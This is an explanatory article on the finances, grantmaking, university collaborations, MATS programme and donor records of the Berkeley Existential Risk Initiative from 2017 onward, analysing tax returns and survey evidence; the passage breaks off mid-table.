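# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's annual reports and fundraising appeals, 2018–2023

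## What BERI does and how to read its accounts

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that gives practical help to people working to reduce existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2017. Most of the people it helps belong to university research groups. BERI buys equipment for them, hires engineers and assistants, and arranges travel and events, paying for most of this with donations. It calls such an arrangement with a research group a collaboration. BERI reports on its 2026 home page that it has spent more than $33 million on programmes since 2017.

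### Why a university group would need an outside charity

Academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical, administrative and other support services, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Open Philanthropy's note on its 2017 award to BERI. BERI went further on an earlier version of its home page, offering to help with things that are "difficult or impossible" through university administration.

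In its 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI described two early jobs for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group at UC Berkeley that became its first main collaborator. CHAI had arranged its first conference at short notice and outside office hours, when no university staff were free to help with the setup, so BERI hired an event coordinator. A student, Smitha Milli, had been responsible for CHAI's website. BERI lent CHAI a web developer, who usually made changes the same day they were requested, and Milli reported having more attention left for AI safety research. Neither job was hard or expensive, but the university had no quick way to get them done.

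BERI can move faster because it is a separate employer and buyer. It can hire a contractor for a trial, typically of two months, and offer a longer contract if the work is good. The contractor works for the research group while BERI handles the pay and paperwork. According to the proposal, young academics advance by publishing papers, so a student gains little from tidying a software package or rebuilding someone else's result as usable code, whereas an engineer who wants a job in industry can show that work to employers. BERI therefore put a machine learning engineer at the top of its hiring list for CHAI, followed by a generalist for odd jobs, an event coordinator, a typesetter for papers, a Python developer and an illustrator.

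The offer was much the same six years later. *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, a call for applications from July 2023, lists equipment, software, food, an Uber account for travel and the hiring of experts as common examples.

The 2017 evidence of how much researchers needed BERI's help is mostly testimony from people BERI had already helped, in a document asking for money. Open Philanthropy called its own view an "impression". Neither organisation measured how long university purchasing or hiring took. The examples are believable, but they do not show how much research the delays prevented.

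### The first grants and the people in charge

BERI incorporated in February 2017 and received its first recorded grant a month later. Critch had asked the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations for projects meant to improve the long-run future, for $50,000. The fund's *March 2017* (2017) explains that its manager gave $14,838.02 because that was all the fund held. The rest came from the EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund, a kind of charitable account. BERI had almost no results to judge, so the manager Relied on the idea making sense, Critch seeming able to carry it out, and the possibility of checking in a year or two how helpful BERI had been. The manager admitted to not looking hard at whether someone else would have funded BERI.

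Open Philanthropy awarded BERI a much larger sum, $403,890, in July 2017. This was the amount BERI had requested to cover 18 months. Of this, $162,490 was core funding for BERI's own staff and running costs, and $241,400 was to pay contractors for the CHAI collaboration. When it applied, BERI had roughly $50,000 available, including nearly $15,000 in pledges and a $5,000 loan. BERI also described what it could do with another $245,810, mainly by giving the same contractors more work with CHAI and other researchers, but the award did not include this additional amount.

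BERI then had a volunteer executive director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. The director was also a full-time researcher and wanted to give BERI no more than a day a week, so the proposal included a deputy who might eventually take over. Sawyer Bernath began running BERI in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Bernath was in charge for the whole period of the annual reports and signed the 2023 tax return as executive director in November 2024. The return, reproduced in Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, lists Critch as unpaid board chair and president, working one hour a week. The executive director is now Elizabeth Cooper, according to a 2026 BERI job advertisement.

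### The public record and its gaps

BERI published no annual reports for its first three years. It wrote blog posts, activity updates covering a month or two at a time, and one semi-annual report. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* draws on updates for October, November and December 2017, for January 2018, and for February and March 2018 together. These updates are useful for dates and individual grants, but they are news items and can't be relied on to add up to a year's accounts.

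BERI's *Semi-annual report* dates from 2017 and does not cover 2018, although an online bibliography lists it under 2018 and other listings date it to August 2018. Timelines Wiki cites it as "BERI's semi-annual report, August 2017", links it to a first blog post of 12 September 2017, and records that the wiki's editor looked at the page in February 2018, which rules out the August 2018 date. The contents also fit the earlier date. According to the bibliography's summary, the report covers research assistance, setting up internal operations and a plan to provide personal assistants for researchers, which sounds like the work of a charity six months old.

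The record is much better from 2020 on. BERI's *Transparency* page has annual reports for 2020 through 2023. BERI's staff write these reports, which the charity describes as "qualitative summaries" of its activities. Cooper, then deputy director, estimated in *BERI is Hiring* (2024) that external communications, including the annual report, took 8% of the job, and finance, including audit preparation, another 15%.

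BERI posts audited financial statements for 2017 and for 2020 to 2023. For 2019 it posts only a review, in which an accountant asks questions and looks for unusual figures but doesn't test the records as an auditor would. It lists nothing for 2018. That gap is especially important because BERI spent more in 2018 than in any other year before 2023.

BERI's tax returns fill part of this gap. US charities file a Form 990 every year with their income, their spending and the pay of their best-paid people, and BERI's returns run without a break from 2017. They arrive late (Bernath signed the 2023 return more than ten months after the year ended) and give little detail on what any one collaboration received. Sites that republish the returns add their own labels, which are less reliable than the dollar figures. Siviq, for instance, marks BERI as having prepared no audited statements for 2023, although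 BERI ticked the box for an independent audit in the return itself.

Donors are harder to trace because US law lets a public charity withhold their names from the public copy of its return. BERI publishes a voluntary list of donors, but says it names only those who have explicitly agreed. It groups everyone else under a single "all others" line for each year. Many donors never replied or were never asked, so readers can't infer anything from a missing name.

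BERI also planned from the start to leave some information out of its public documents. In the 2017 proposal, it undertook to record the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, how satisfied researchers were and how many hours contractors worked, and to share this with funders in confidence but keep it off the website. Its main test of success was whether collaborators ended up feeling satisfied and supported, which it thought a useful proxy so long as it had chosen the right collaborators. Readers of the public documents can trace the money quite well but have much less evidence of whether the help made a difference.

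### Restricted funds, net assets and donor-advised funds

Net assets are what a charity owns minus what it owes at the end of the year, so they can include things other than cash. According to Siviq, BERI owned $6.99 million in assets and owed $0.88 million at the end of 2023, which left net assets of $6.12 million. Its assets included $5.96 million in cash and savings, but also $558,739 of equipment and $421,888 of prepaid expenses, which can't be used to pay staff.

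Much of that cash was already committed. A charity may spend restricted funds only on the purpose the donor named. In November 2022, BERI received an award of $2,047,268 for ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), a research training programme whose money and staff it handled in this period. BERI could not have spent that money on a new server for CHAI. Good Ventures, a foundation that gives on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists the award on its page *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. At the end of 2023, restricted funds made up $5,419,467 of BERI's net assets, or 89%. The unrestricted remainder was $697,155, slightly less than a year earlier, although total net assets had grown.

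$697,155 would have covered about five weeks of BERI's total spending at the 2023 rate, but it would have lasted longer in practice because most of that spending was on projects with their own restricted money. *BERI is Hiring* says that, apart from a tiny core team, BERI's employees and contractors all work inside the groups it supports. The wages in the tax return are mostly a cost of these collaborations, and core costs are much smaller. In 2023, for example, the five employees who earned more than Bernath were a policy analyst, two machine learning engineers and the two co-directors of MATS.

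Timing causes more confusion than restrictions do. BERI uses accrual accounting, so it can record income and costs before cash moves. Under US accounting rules, a charity records an unconditional gift as income when the donor commits to it, even if the gift is restricted and the work will take years. If the gift has conditions, the charity records the income once it meets them. It records the spending later, as it hires people, buys things or pays grants. A large gift therefore produces a surplus in one year and deficits in the years after it, even if the charity is doing no better or worse than before. The clearest example is BERI's first year, 2017, when it had revenue of $8.28 million and spent $0.67 million, according to the first-year return on Siviq. This was partly because a gift of about $5 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, arrived in December.

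BERI sometimes returns grant money. In 2023 it recorded $389,745 as "return of grant funds", all of it under management costs. This raised its reported management costs to $742,769, or 11% of spending. Without the returned grants, overhead was $353,024, or about 5%. Even the lower figure is not an exact measure of core costs, because the time core staff spend on collaborations can count as programme spending.

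A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays money in and later recommends where it should go, but the charity legally makes the grant, so the charity's name appears in the tax records. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as BERI's largest funder, at $12.9 million between 2020 and 2024. The foundation runs donor-advised funds for many donors, and the total does not show who recommended the grants. BERI warns that the list on its own website may give the name of the adviser, who recommended the grant, instead of the legal donor. The same gift can therefore appear under different names in the filings and on the website, and adding the two sources together would count it twice.

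### Yearly totals, 2017–2024

The figures below come from BERI's tax returns, as they appear on Siviq. Spending includes grants to other people and organisations as well as BERI's own services and running costs.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | $8,278,780 | $668,662 | $7,610,118 |
| 2018 | $1,668,068 | $3,839,522 | $5,438,664 |
| 2019 | $860,570 | $3,505,219 | $2,857,038 |
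| 2020 | $1,951,993 | $2,804,516 | $2,004,515 |
| 2021 | $2,796,484 | $2,449,349 | $2,372,706 |
| 2022 | $6,862,246 | $3,434,694 | $5,800,258 |
| 2023 | $7,268,852 | $6,952,488 | $6,116,622 |
| 2024 | $5,758,271 | $7,565,461 | $4,309,432 |

Each year's closing net assets should equal the previous year's plus revenue minus spending. They do, except in 2019 and 2021, when they were $63,023 and $21,056 higher. Form 990 has separate lines for corrections to earlier years and similar changes, which would account for differences of that size.

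From 2018 to 2020 BERI spent $10.1 million against revenue of $4.5 million. It covered the difference with income from 2017, its first year, and its net assets fell by almost three quarters. Donors had given much of the 2017 income for BERI to give away, so they intended the balance to fall. The low revenue in 2019 is more worrying. BERI took in $860,570 that year, about a quarter of what it spent, and could not have continued that way for long.

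BERI's net assets fell to a low of $2.0 million at the end of 2020. Spending kept falling for another year, to $2.4 million in 2021, 36% below 2018 and the lowest for any year after BERI's first. BERI also ran a small surplus of $347,135 in 2021, its first since 2017.

BERI then grew very quickly, and MATS was a large part of the reason. In 2022, revenue rose to almost two and a half times its 2021 level, while spending rose by 40%. Spending caught up in 2023, when it doubled. This lag is expected when restricted grants arrive before the work they fund. In 2024, BERI spent more than in any earlier year, and its net assets fell by $1.8 million. Because so much of the balance was restricted at the start of that year, the deficit may only reflect BERI paying out earlier grants to their intended recipients.

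## 2018–2019: grants paid from Jaan Tallinn's gift

In December 2017 Jaan Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI's grants programme, roughly twelve times what Open Philanthropy had awarded BERI five months earlier. Open Philanthropy's award paid for BERI's staff and for services to CHAI, whereas Tallinn's gift was for BERI to give away. BERI had been set up to hire event coordinators and lend out web developers, and now had to choose between organisations asking for grants.

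Tallinn's gift explains most of the deficits BERI ran in 2018 and 2019. Over those two years, BERI spent $7.3 million and took in $2.5 million, according to the returns on Siviq. The $4.8 million gap is close to the size of the gift, but this is partly a coincidence, because BERI was also paying for its own services and began 2018 with about $2.6 million besides Tallinn's money. Still, without the gift, the same spending would have emptied its accounts during 2019.

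### Grants to organisations

BERI had opened its grants programme on 25 September 2017, before the large gift arrived. Timelines Wiki lists these grants up to March 2018:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose, where known |
|---|---|---:|---|
| September 2017 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $100,000 | One of the programme's first two grants |
| September 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | One of the programme's first two grants |
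| October 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $50,000 | |
| November 2017 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $20,000 | Conference on AI, ethics and society |
| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Given during MIRI's year-end fundraiser |
| December 2017 | Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $100,000 | |
| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | General support, to help buy a permanent venue |
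| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | Development of LessWrong 2.0 |
| February or March 2018 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $5,000 | Spring symposium on AI and society |

MIRI does research on AI alignment, and the Future of Life Institute works on risks from powerful technologies. CFAR runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. LessWrong 2.0 was a rebuilt version of an online forum where many people in this field discuss ideas.

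The grants from September to November 2017 can't have come from the December gift. Tallinn may still have funded them, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which later took over much of this work, credits the programme's funding to "donations" from Tallinn, in the plural.

CFAR received $1 million of the $1,375,000 in the table, and all but $5,000 of the 2018 money. The venue grant alone was more than BERI's total spending in 2017. A building is also an unusual choice for a young funder's largest early grant. It can be useful for decades, but its effect on existential risk depends on who meets there and what they do afterwards, which is hard to check.

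On 1 December 2017 BERI also announced an experimental programme of computing grants. Timelines Wiki records the launch but no awards, so the programme's size is unknown.

The 2018 grants in the table add up to $905,000, less than a quarter of what BERI spent that year. The best evidence for later grants is totals that other sites have compiled from tax filings. Intellispect counts 18 grants, apparently to organisations, worth $5,923,837 between 2018 and 2022. Subtracting the payments listed for 2021 and 2022 leaves about $5.3 million for 2018 to 2020, just over half of what BERI spent in those years. Impala, a site that sells data on funders, puts BERI's grants to CFAR at a total of $1.7 million. That is roughly $600,000 more than the sum of the CFAR grants in the table and a small one from 2022, so CFAR must have received further large grants after March 2018.

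### Grants to individuals

In 2018 BERI also announced a first round of Project Grants to pay people directly, with a budget of $750,000 and a deadline of 30 June. BERI meant the grants for people who would need less oversight than a typical contractor. Unlike contractors, grantees had no trial period, so BERI relied much more on picking the right person.

A full-time grantee could receive up to $300,000 a year for salary and expenses, including at most $150,000 in salary. Both limits fell in proportion to the time spent on the project, so someone working one day a week could receive up to $60,000 a year, including at most $30,000 in salary. Grantees could also leave part of the grant with BERI to reimburse expenses or pay contractors, so that this part did not count as their income.

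Many likely applicants already had jobs, and much of the announcement is about their employers. Grantees could commit at most 50 hours a week to BERI and any other employer combined. Anyone cutting their hours at another job needed that employer's written agreement. If the employer was a university or public charity, BERI gave up all claim to intellectual property from the project, partly to simplify those negotiations. It said it could not do the same for other employers.

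BERI expected some projects to fail. A grantee who didn't finish had to report on the difficulties and what they had learned, and BERI could ask for the money back if it saw neither a strong effort nor a valuable lesson. One reader of the announcement objected that the grants were valuable largely because they gave people enough financial security to take on a risky project, and that someone who feared having to repay the money after six or twelve months would feel much less secure. BERI replied that it was quite unlikely to ask for repayment, and offered nervous grantees regular check-ins or an agreement in advance on what would count as a strong effort. This was a reasonable answer, but BERI kept the rule, and grantees had to know to ask for the extra protection.

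An anonymous committee chose the winners. BERI required at least three members, each with a year or more of leadership, management or research experience at an institution focused on humanity's long-term survival and flourishing. At least 21% had to come from outside BERI, so a committee of three needed only one outsider. Anonymity may have protected members from lobbying, but it also prevented applicants from checking whether a member had a personal or professional interest in the result.

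Grantable's *Project Grants Program* reports that BERI received 55 applications and made 18 awards totaling $799,465, about $49,000 over the original budget. The awards ranged from $1,900 to $150,000 and averaged about $44,000. They covered technical AI safety, AI policy, forecasting platforms and community building, including "circling" (a group conversation practice) for existential risk researchers.

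The committee spent about 77 hours on the round, an average of 84 minutes per application, though it presumably spent less time on weak applications than on strong ones. It contacted references and considered, among other things, each applicant's record, the project's possible harms and what would happen if BERI did not fund it. It then sent its recommendations to BERI's "First Grant Fund Committee" and board for approval. BERI concluded that its reference forms had been unclear and planned to improve them for future rounds.

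### The Support Fund and the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative

In October 2017, before the Tallinn gift arrived, Critch wrote a post for BERI's blog about growth, ethics and oversight. It drew on two earlier personal essays about "deserving trust". In the second, Critch wanted to know that the work deserved the trust societies and institutions had already placed in it, regardless of its effect on anyone's reputation.

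In January 2018, a month after the gift, BERI incorporated the BERI Support Fund. The fund was supposed to add oversight of BERI's grantmaking, but it is unclear how. The Timelines Wiki entry, which was written with access to BERI's own page on the fund, includes the question "(how?)". As a separate corporation, the fund would have had its own board, which may also have had to approve grants.

BERI's 2021 tax return, on Siviq, records a consolidated audit, which means that the auditor combined BERI's accounts with those of at least one related body. The 2023 return, from after the Support Fund had closed, records an audit of BERI alone. Based on this limited evidence, the fund was probably a separate legal entity under BERI's control. If so, it could have added a formal step to each decision, but it would not have been an independent check on BERI.

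On 7 April 2018 BERI announced the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative, or BAXCI ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Anna Salamon of CFAR joined BERI as a volunteer to manage it. The announcement contained no specific plans for activities. By then BERI had given $1 million to CFAR, its largest known grantee. Nothing in Timelines Wiki suggests that Salamon had any part in BERI's decisions about CFAR, but this kind of overlap between BERI and a grantee made outside oversight worth having.

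### The hand-off to SFF

BERI distributed Tallinn's money to organisations for less than two years before deciding to stop. Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, reposted the announcement of this decision on 27 August 2019. BERI planned for "one or more other teams and/or processes" separate from itself to take over its role in Tallinn's grants to charities. It expected Tallinn to keep funding work on existential risk through other grantmakers.

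BERI gave no reason for the decision in the passage that Griffes quotes. Plausibly, grantmaking had little to do with the services BERI was founded to provide, and its main donor could support the same organisations without BERI. BERI put Critch, who had been instrumental in making the grants, in charge of the hand-off. It also expected Critch to remain an independent adviser on Tallinn's grants, so Tallinn could keep the same adviser after the money stopped passing through BERI.

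The announcement did not cover grants to individuals. BERI would continue to administer those connected with its collaborations, and had not decided whether to ask Tallinn to fund another open competition like the one in 2018. This probably explains why BERI's later returns still list payments to individuals, including $160,793 to people in the United States in 2023.

The main successor was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which says it began in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from BERI's programme for organisations. SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund" that collects and evaluates applications to help donors decide where to give. It has since grown much larger than BERI's programme, and expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in its 2026 rounds.

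BERI's tax filings probably list this grant under another recipient's name. Impala shows $2.5 million from BERI to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, more than BERI gave to any other recipient, but gives no date or purpose. SFF has a donor-advised fund at that foundation, so the filings would list a grant to SFF as a grant to the foundation.

The other returns show that BERI spent far too little in 2017 to have paid the $2.5 million that year, and they don't list the foundation as a recipient in any year from 2021 to 2024. That leaves 2018, 2019 or 2020, which fits SFF's account, so most of the $2.5 million is very likely SFF's starting money. The remaining $500,000 or so might be a second payment to SFF or a grant to another fund at the foundation, or SFF may have rounded its figure down.

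If BERI recorded the $2 million transfer as 2019 spending, it made up 57% of that year's total, and everything else BERI did cost about $1.5 million. In that case, BERI's own activity shrank much more than its total spending, which fell only slightly from 2018. The transfer may also help explain why revenue was so low in 2019, since BERI no longer needed new money from Tallinn for grants to organisations.

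### Closing the grants programme

BERI took another three years to finish the job. In 2021 it gave $531,227 to Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, a Californian charity that provides a legal home for other people's projects. The return on Siviq lists the purpose as "Survival and Flourishing" and describes the money as for regranting, meaning the recipient would pass it on as its own grants. Despite the similar name, the payment did not go to SFF's account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It made up more than a fifth of BERI's spending that year. BERI was also still administering three project grants.

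BERI closed both the grants programme and the Support Fund in 2022. According to the return on Intellispect, it finished administering its last grants to individuals and gave the programme's remaining money to another organisation "for a similar program". It did the same with what was left of BAXCI's money.

The return lists only two grants to organisations in 2022. Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs received $20,996, again for Survival and Flourishing, and CFAR received $70,125 for Lightcone Infrastructure, the team behind LessWrong 2.0. Judging by their stated purposes, the first was almost certainly the last of the grants programme, and the second was probably the money from BAXCI.

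## 2020–2023: services for university groups and the growth of MATS

As BERI wound down its grantmaking, it returned to the kind of practical help it had first given CHAI, this time for many more university groups. It had 14 university collaborations in January 2022 and was working with 37 groups two years later. But by 2023, a single training programme, MATS, cost BERI more than all these collaborations combined.

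### How a collaboration works

University research groups and individual academics apply for BERI's free services when it opens a call. The deadline was 26 June in 2022 and 31 August in 2023. The 2023 call was for trial collaborators, so a new group starts with a trial and may later become one of BERI's main collaborators. In its 2023 tax return on Siviq, BERI describes the trials as smaller and more exploratory than the main collaborations, and as involving a wider variety of academic groups.

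A trial limits how much BERI risks on a group it doesn't know. Food or software for a trial group costs little, whereas a main collaboration can include hiring someone full-time. In 2023 BERI spent $220,664 on all its trials and $2,262,810 on its main collaborations, which were with groups at UC Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, UMass Amherst, Stanford and Princeton.

CHAI's engineers are the best documented example. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $250,000 for BERI to hire machine learning research engineers to work only with CHAI. Open Philanthropy had talked to professors and students and believed that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. In November 2019 it recommended another $705,000 over two years for the collaboration, including a year of support for machine learning researchers on BERI's payroll. BERI therefore began 2020 with money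 for the job it had put at the top of its hiring list in 2017.

BERI later did something similar for the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at UMass Amherst. It advertised for a full-time engineer to write a software library for "Seldonian" machine-learning algorithms, which limit the probability of behaviour that the user has defined as unacceptable. Academics could use the library for research on safe machine learning, and companies could use it in high-risk applications. BERI had funding for at least a year, which it thought was long enough to build the core functions. BERI had said that students have little reason to take on this sort of work.

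Other projects were probably much smaller. Teesside University's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund* records a project that ran from January to December 2021 to explore research on the existential risks of AI. Teesside, in the north of England, is not among the handful of famous universities that BERI usually names when it describes its work.

### Four years of growth

At the start of 2020, BERI's priority was to find more groups to help. Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 in general support that year to help BERI establish new collaborations. In a call for applicants during the COVID-19 pandemic, BERI offered to help people "try out new ways of getting things done". It also reported providing over $1 million of administrative and operational support since 2017 to groups at UC Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. BERI had spent about $8 million in total by the end of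 2019, so this support, its original line of work, had used only a small part of its money.

BERI helped 47 people in 2021, according to its account of its collaborator survey, and had 14 university collaborations by January 2022. It spent about $1.9 million in 2021, not counting the leftover grant money it passed to Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs.

BERI also began handling money for a training programme at Stanford. Good Ventures lists a May 2021 award of $210,000 to BERI for stipends in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's summer research fellowship. Paying fellows, like helping a laboratory buy equipment, requires someone who can move money quickly.

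By June 2022, BERI put its support for university groups at over $4 million. Bernath's July advertisement, *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* (posted as sawyer, 2022), put the number of research groups at 22. Bernath was still running the organisation alone, and the deputy would be BERI's first "core" hire in three years. The deputy's main task would be to help grow the university collaborations programme, with an expected salary of $70,000 to $100,000.

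One person was therefore responsible for a charity that spent $3.4 million that year. Bernath had to oversee contracts, payroll and purchases for 22 groups. This kept overhead low, but BERI had no other core staff to take over during an illness or a long absence.

**2023.** The deputy's arrival brought the core staff to two. In a post about its plans for 2024, BERI reported that it had taken on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any previous year, and that it now worked with 37 university groups. It had also spent a lot of time on internal projects to prepare for 2024. Total spending doubled to almost $7 million.

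The number of groups is a rough measure of growth, because a group with an Uber account and a few software licences counts the same as one with a full-time engineer. BERI's running total of support is more informative. It rose by about $2 million in thirteen months, from over $4 million in June 2022 to over $6 million in July 2023. BERI's total spending over the same period was probably above $5 million, if it spent at an even rate within each year. The running total must therefore leave out a large part of BERI's work, and the obvious candidate is MATS. The 2023 return supports this, because main and trial collaborations together came to $2.48 million for the year, close to the pace of the running total.

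### What collaborators said in January 2022

BERI's evidence that its help made a difference comes mainly from an anonymous survey of people it had helped. BERI sent the survey to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, and 28 replied. In choosing whom to survey, BERI favoured people it had helped recently, but it also included some who had worked closely with it before 2021.

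On average, respondents said that 35% of their BERI-supported projects would not have happened without BERI's help, and that another 54% would have happened, but more slowly or with more of their own time and effort. BERI apparently made little difference to the remaining 11% or so.

Respondents also estimated that BERI had made 1% of projects slower or more difficult. Only 23 people answered this question. Twenty-two reported no such projects and one put the share at 20%, so the 1% average comes entirely from one response.

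The comments were mostly about speed and ease. One respondent liked getting simple help with processes that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible", and another doubted whether they could have set up their organisation without BERI. The criticisms were mild. One person thought BERI's advice was good about 90% of the time and wished they had sometimes followed their own intuition. Another had lost BERI's support on leaving an eligible organisation and had to move their operations elsewhere. A third's only complaint was that there wasn't more of BERI. To protect anonymity, BERI cut identifying details from the comments and left out one comment.

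The survey is good evidence that the people who replied found BERI easy to work with. Their answers support Bernath's summary in the 2022 job advertisement, "people like BERI". The 35% figure is much weaker evidence.

Thirty of the 58 people didn't reply, and satisfied users may have been more willing to fill in the form. In the extreme case that all 30 had answered that none of their projects depended on BERI, the average would have been 17% instead of 35%. BERI also left out groups it had turned down, which could have shown how often similar projects went ahead without it.

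The averages also give equal weight to someone who had used BERI for one project and someone who had used it for twenty, so a 35% average across respondents is not the same as 35% of projects. BERI pointed out this problem itself.

The hardest problem, which even a perfect response rate would not have solved, is that respondents had to guess what would have happened without BERI. A researcher who had spent months failing to get a purchase through the university could probably guess well, but one who went straight to BERI may never have learned whether the university, another charity or a more patient colleague could have done the job. Respondents also had a reason to answer generously, since they were receiving free services from a charity that needed to impress donors. Anonymity reduces the pressure to flatter BERI, but people who want the services to continue still benefit from a good result.

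The survey also did not measure the value of the projects. Finishing an important experiment a month earlier may have done more to reduce existential risk than holding a workshop that would never have happened without BERI. The answers predate most of the growth described above, so they do not show what BERI achieved with the much larger sums it spent in 2023.

### MATS and the 2023 accounts

MATS connects people who want to work on AI safety with experienced researchers. In the 2023 return on Siviq, BERI describes it as an independent research and educational seminar programme covering AI alignment, interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) and governance. Scholars spend ten weeks doing research with a mentor and attending talks, workshops and networking events with other members of the alignment research community in Berkeley.

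The same return divides BERI's 2023 spending as follows:

| Purpose | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATS | $3,722,621 | 53.5% |
| Main university collaborations | $2,262,810 | 32.5% |
| Trial university collaborations | $220,664 | 3.2% |
| Management | $742,769 | 10.7% |
| Fundraising | $3,624 | 0.1% |
| **Total** | **$6,952,488** | **100%** |

MATS also made up 60% of programme spending, which excludes management and fundraising. BERI spent $3.23 million on everything other than MATS, less than its total spending in 2022. MATS therefore contributed far more to the doubling of BERI's budget in 2023 than the new university groups did, even though BERI added those groups at a record rate.

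Travel was BERI's largest expense other than pay, at $1.57 million, or 23% of all spending. BERI also paid $434,406 for premises, almost all of it for its programmes, and $244,462 for conferences and meetings. The return does not divide these costs between MATS and the universities, but MATS may account for much of them. It gathers scholars in one city for ten weeks and so needs flights, rooms and desks, whereas most university groups already have offices.

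Wages and benefits rose from $0.95 million in 2022 to $2.1 million in 2023. BERI had 30 employees in 2023, only two of whom were core staff. The return also lists 33 people working for BERI outside the US, 28 of them in Europe. That count must include contractors, since it exceeds the total number of employees. BERI spent $914,335 abroad, about two thirds of it on grants.

The pay figures are easy to misread. The return has a line of $978,594 for officers, directors and "key employees", which looks like very high executive pay for a small charity. It is exactly the combined pay of BERI's six best-paid people:

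| Position | Total pay, 2023 |
|---|---:|
| Senior policy analyst | $204,787 |
| Machine learning engineer | $182,185 |
| Co-director of MATS | $155,465 |
| Machine learning engineer | $150,987 |
| Co-director of MATS | $143,237 |
| Executive director of BERI | $141,933 |

Only the last of these people ran BERI. Siviq adds to the confusion by listing BERI's "top officer pay" as $204,787 and ranking it above 76% of similar charities, when that salary belonged to the policy analyst. The analyst may have been working on AI safety standards, for which Open Philanthropy had recommended a $210,000 grant to BERI. It makes sense for BERI to pay specialists more than its director, because the groups it supports have to compete with technology companies for engineers.

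In the same return, BERI describes its "main strategy" as collaborating with university research groups by giving them free services. This fits BERI's aims, since it had spent 2022 and 2023 recruiting university groups and hired a deputy to help recruit more, but it does not reflect where most of the money went. University collaborations accounted for 36% of spending, and a programme that BERI itself called independent accounted for more than half.

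BERI could reasonably reply that it was not choosing between MATS and the university groups, because much of the MATS money was restricted. BERI's core staff may also have spent most of their time on the university groups. A breakdown of their hours would settle this, and BERI should have the data, since its deputy director wrote in 2024 that staff "obsessively track" their time. Even so, a donor who read only the mission statement would not have known that MATS was BERI's largest activity.

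### Predictions, goals and what happened next

BERI ended its annual reports for 2020 and 2021 with predictions about its activities in the following year. For 2024, it also published a list of goals, which it presented as a challenge to itself and a way to be more transparent and accountable. A goal commits a charity to what it thinks it ought to achieve, whereas a charity can accurately predict that it will add few collaborators and still be doing badly.

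BERI did well on its most consistently stated aim, working with more university groups. It went from groups at three universities in the pandemic call to 14 collaborations in January 2022 and 37 groups two years later. These counts measure how widely BERI spread its services, but they are weak evidence of how much each group gained from them.

BERI's spending rose again in 2024, by 9% to $7.57 million. This suggests that either MATS kept using BERI's accounts for at least part of the year or BERI paid the remaining MATS money to another organisation. Otherwise, spending would have roughly halved unless other projects had grown extremely quickly. BERI's April 2026 update does not mention MATS.

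By then BERI had many more projects. The update lists more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and "$8.26M in grants in 2025". This probably means grants BERI received. If it had paid out that much in one year, its programme spending since 2017 would likely be well above the total of about $33 million on its 2026 home page.

BERI also changed its description of itself to one that matches its 2023 accounts much more closely. Its previous home page called collaboration with university groups its "primary focus". The 2026 page puts university collaborations alongside fiscally sponsored projects, which operate under BERI's charitable status and leave their finances, hiring and compliance to BERI. *Deputy Director*, a 2026 job advertisement, likewise describes BERI as offering fiscal sponsorship to "university research groups and other projects".

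## Who paid, and what BERI asked donors for

By July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $1.6 million from SFF, according to the EA Forum's entry on the charity. The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given $100,000, and other funders about $5 million. The total of roughly $17 million is plausible, since BERI's returns show revenue of $15.6 million by the end of 2021 and another $6.9 million during 2022.

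Bernath added the figures for Tallinn and the other funders on 20 July 2022, according to the EA Forum's edit history, so those two figures probably come from BERI's own financial records. The entry already included the SFF figure in June, sourced from SFF's announcements.

### One donor under three names

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants, which a funder then pays, and its grant table lists the funder of each. Tallinn's grants to BERI in the 2020 and 2021 rounds total $1,616,000, which is almost certainly the "SFF" money in the EA Forum entry. The entry seems to leave out another $298,000 that Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave BERI in the same rounds.

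Bernath may also have included the $1.6 million in Tallinn's $7 million. If so, the true total was about $15.4 million, slightly less than BERI's revenue through the end of 2021. BERI also received new grants in the first half of 2022, so double counting seems less likely, but the figures are too rounded to be sure.

Tax filings add a third name, that of the charity that legally made the grant. 2021 is a good year to see how this works. Grantable lists four funders for that year: Founders Pledge ($1,596,000), the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($703,000), Vanguard Charitable ($25,000) and Network for Good ($15,578). Founders Pledge, which handles donations for entrepreneurs, gave six purposes for its money. Six of Tallinn's grants, from three SFF rounds, fit them:

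| Purpose in Founders Pledge's filing | Tallinn's grant in SFF's table | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Collaboration with the institute | $478,000 |
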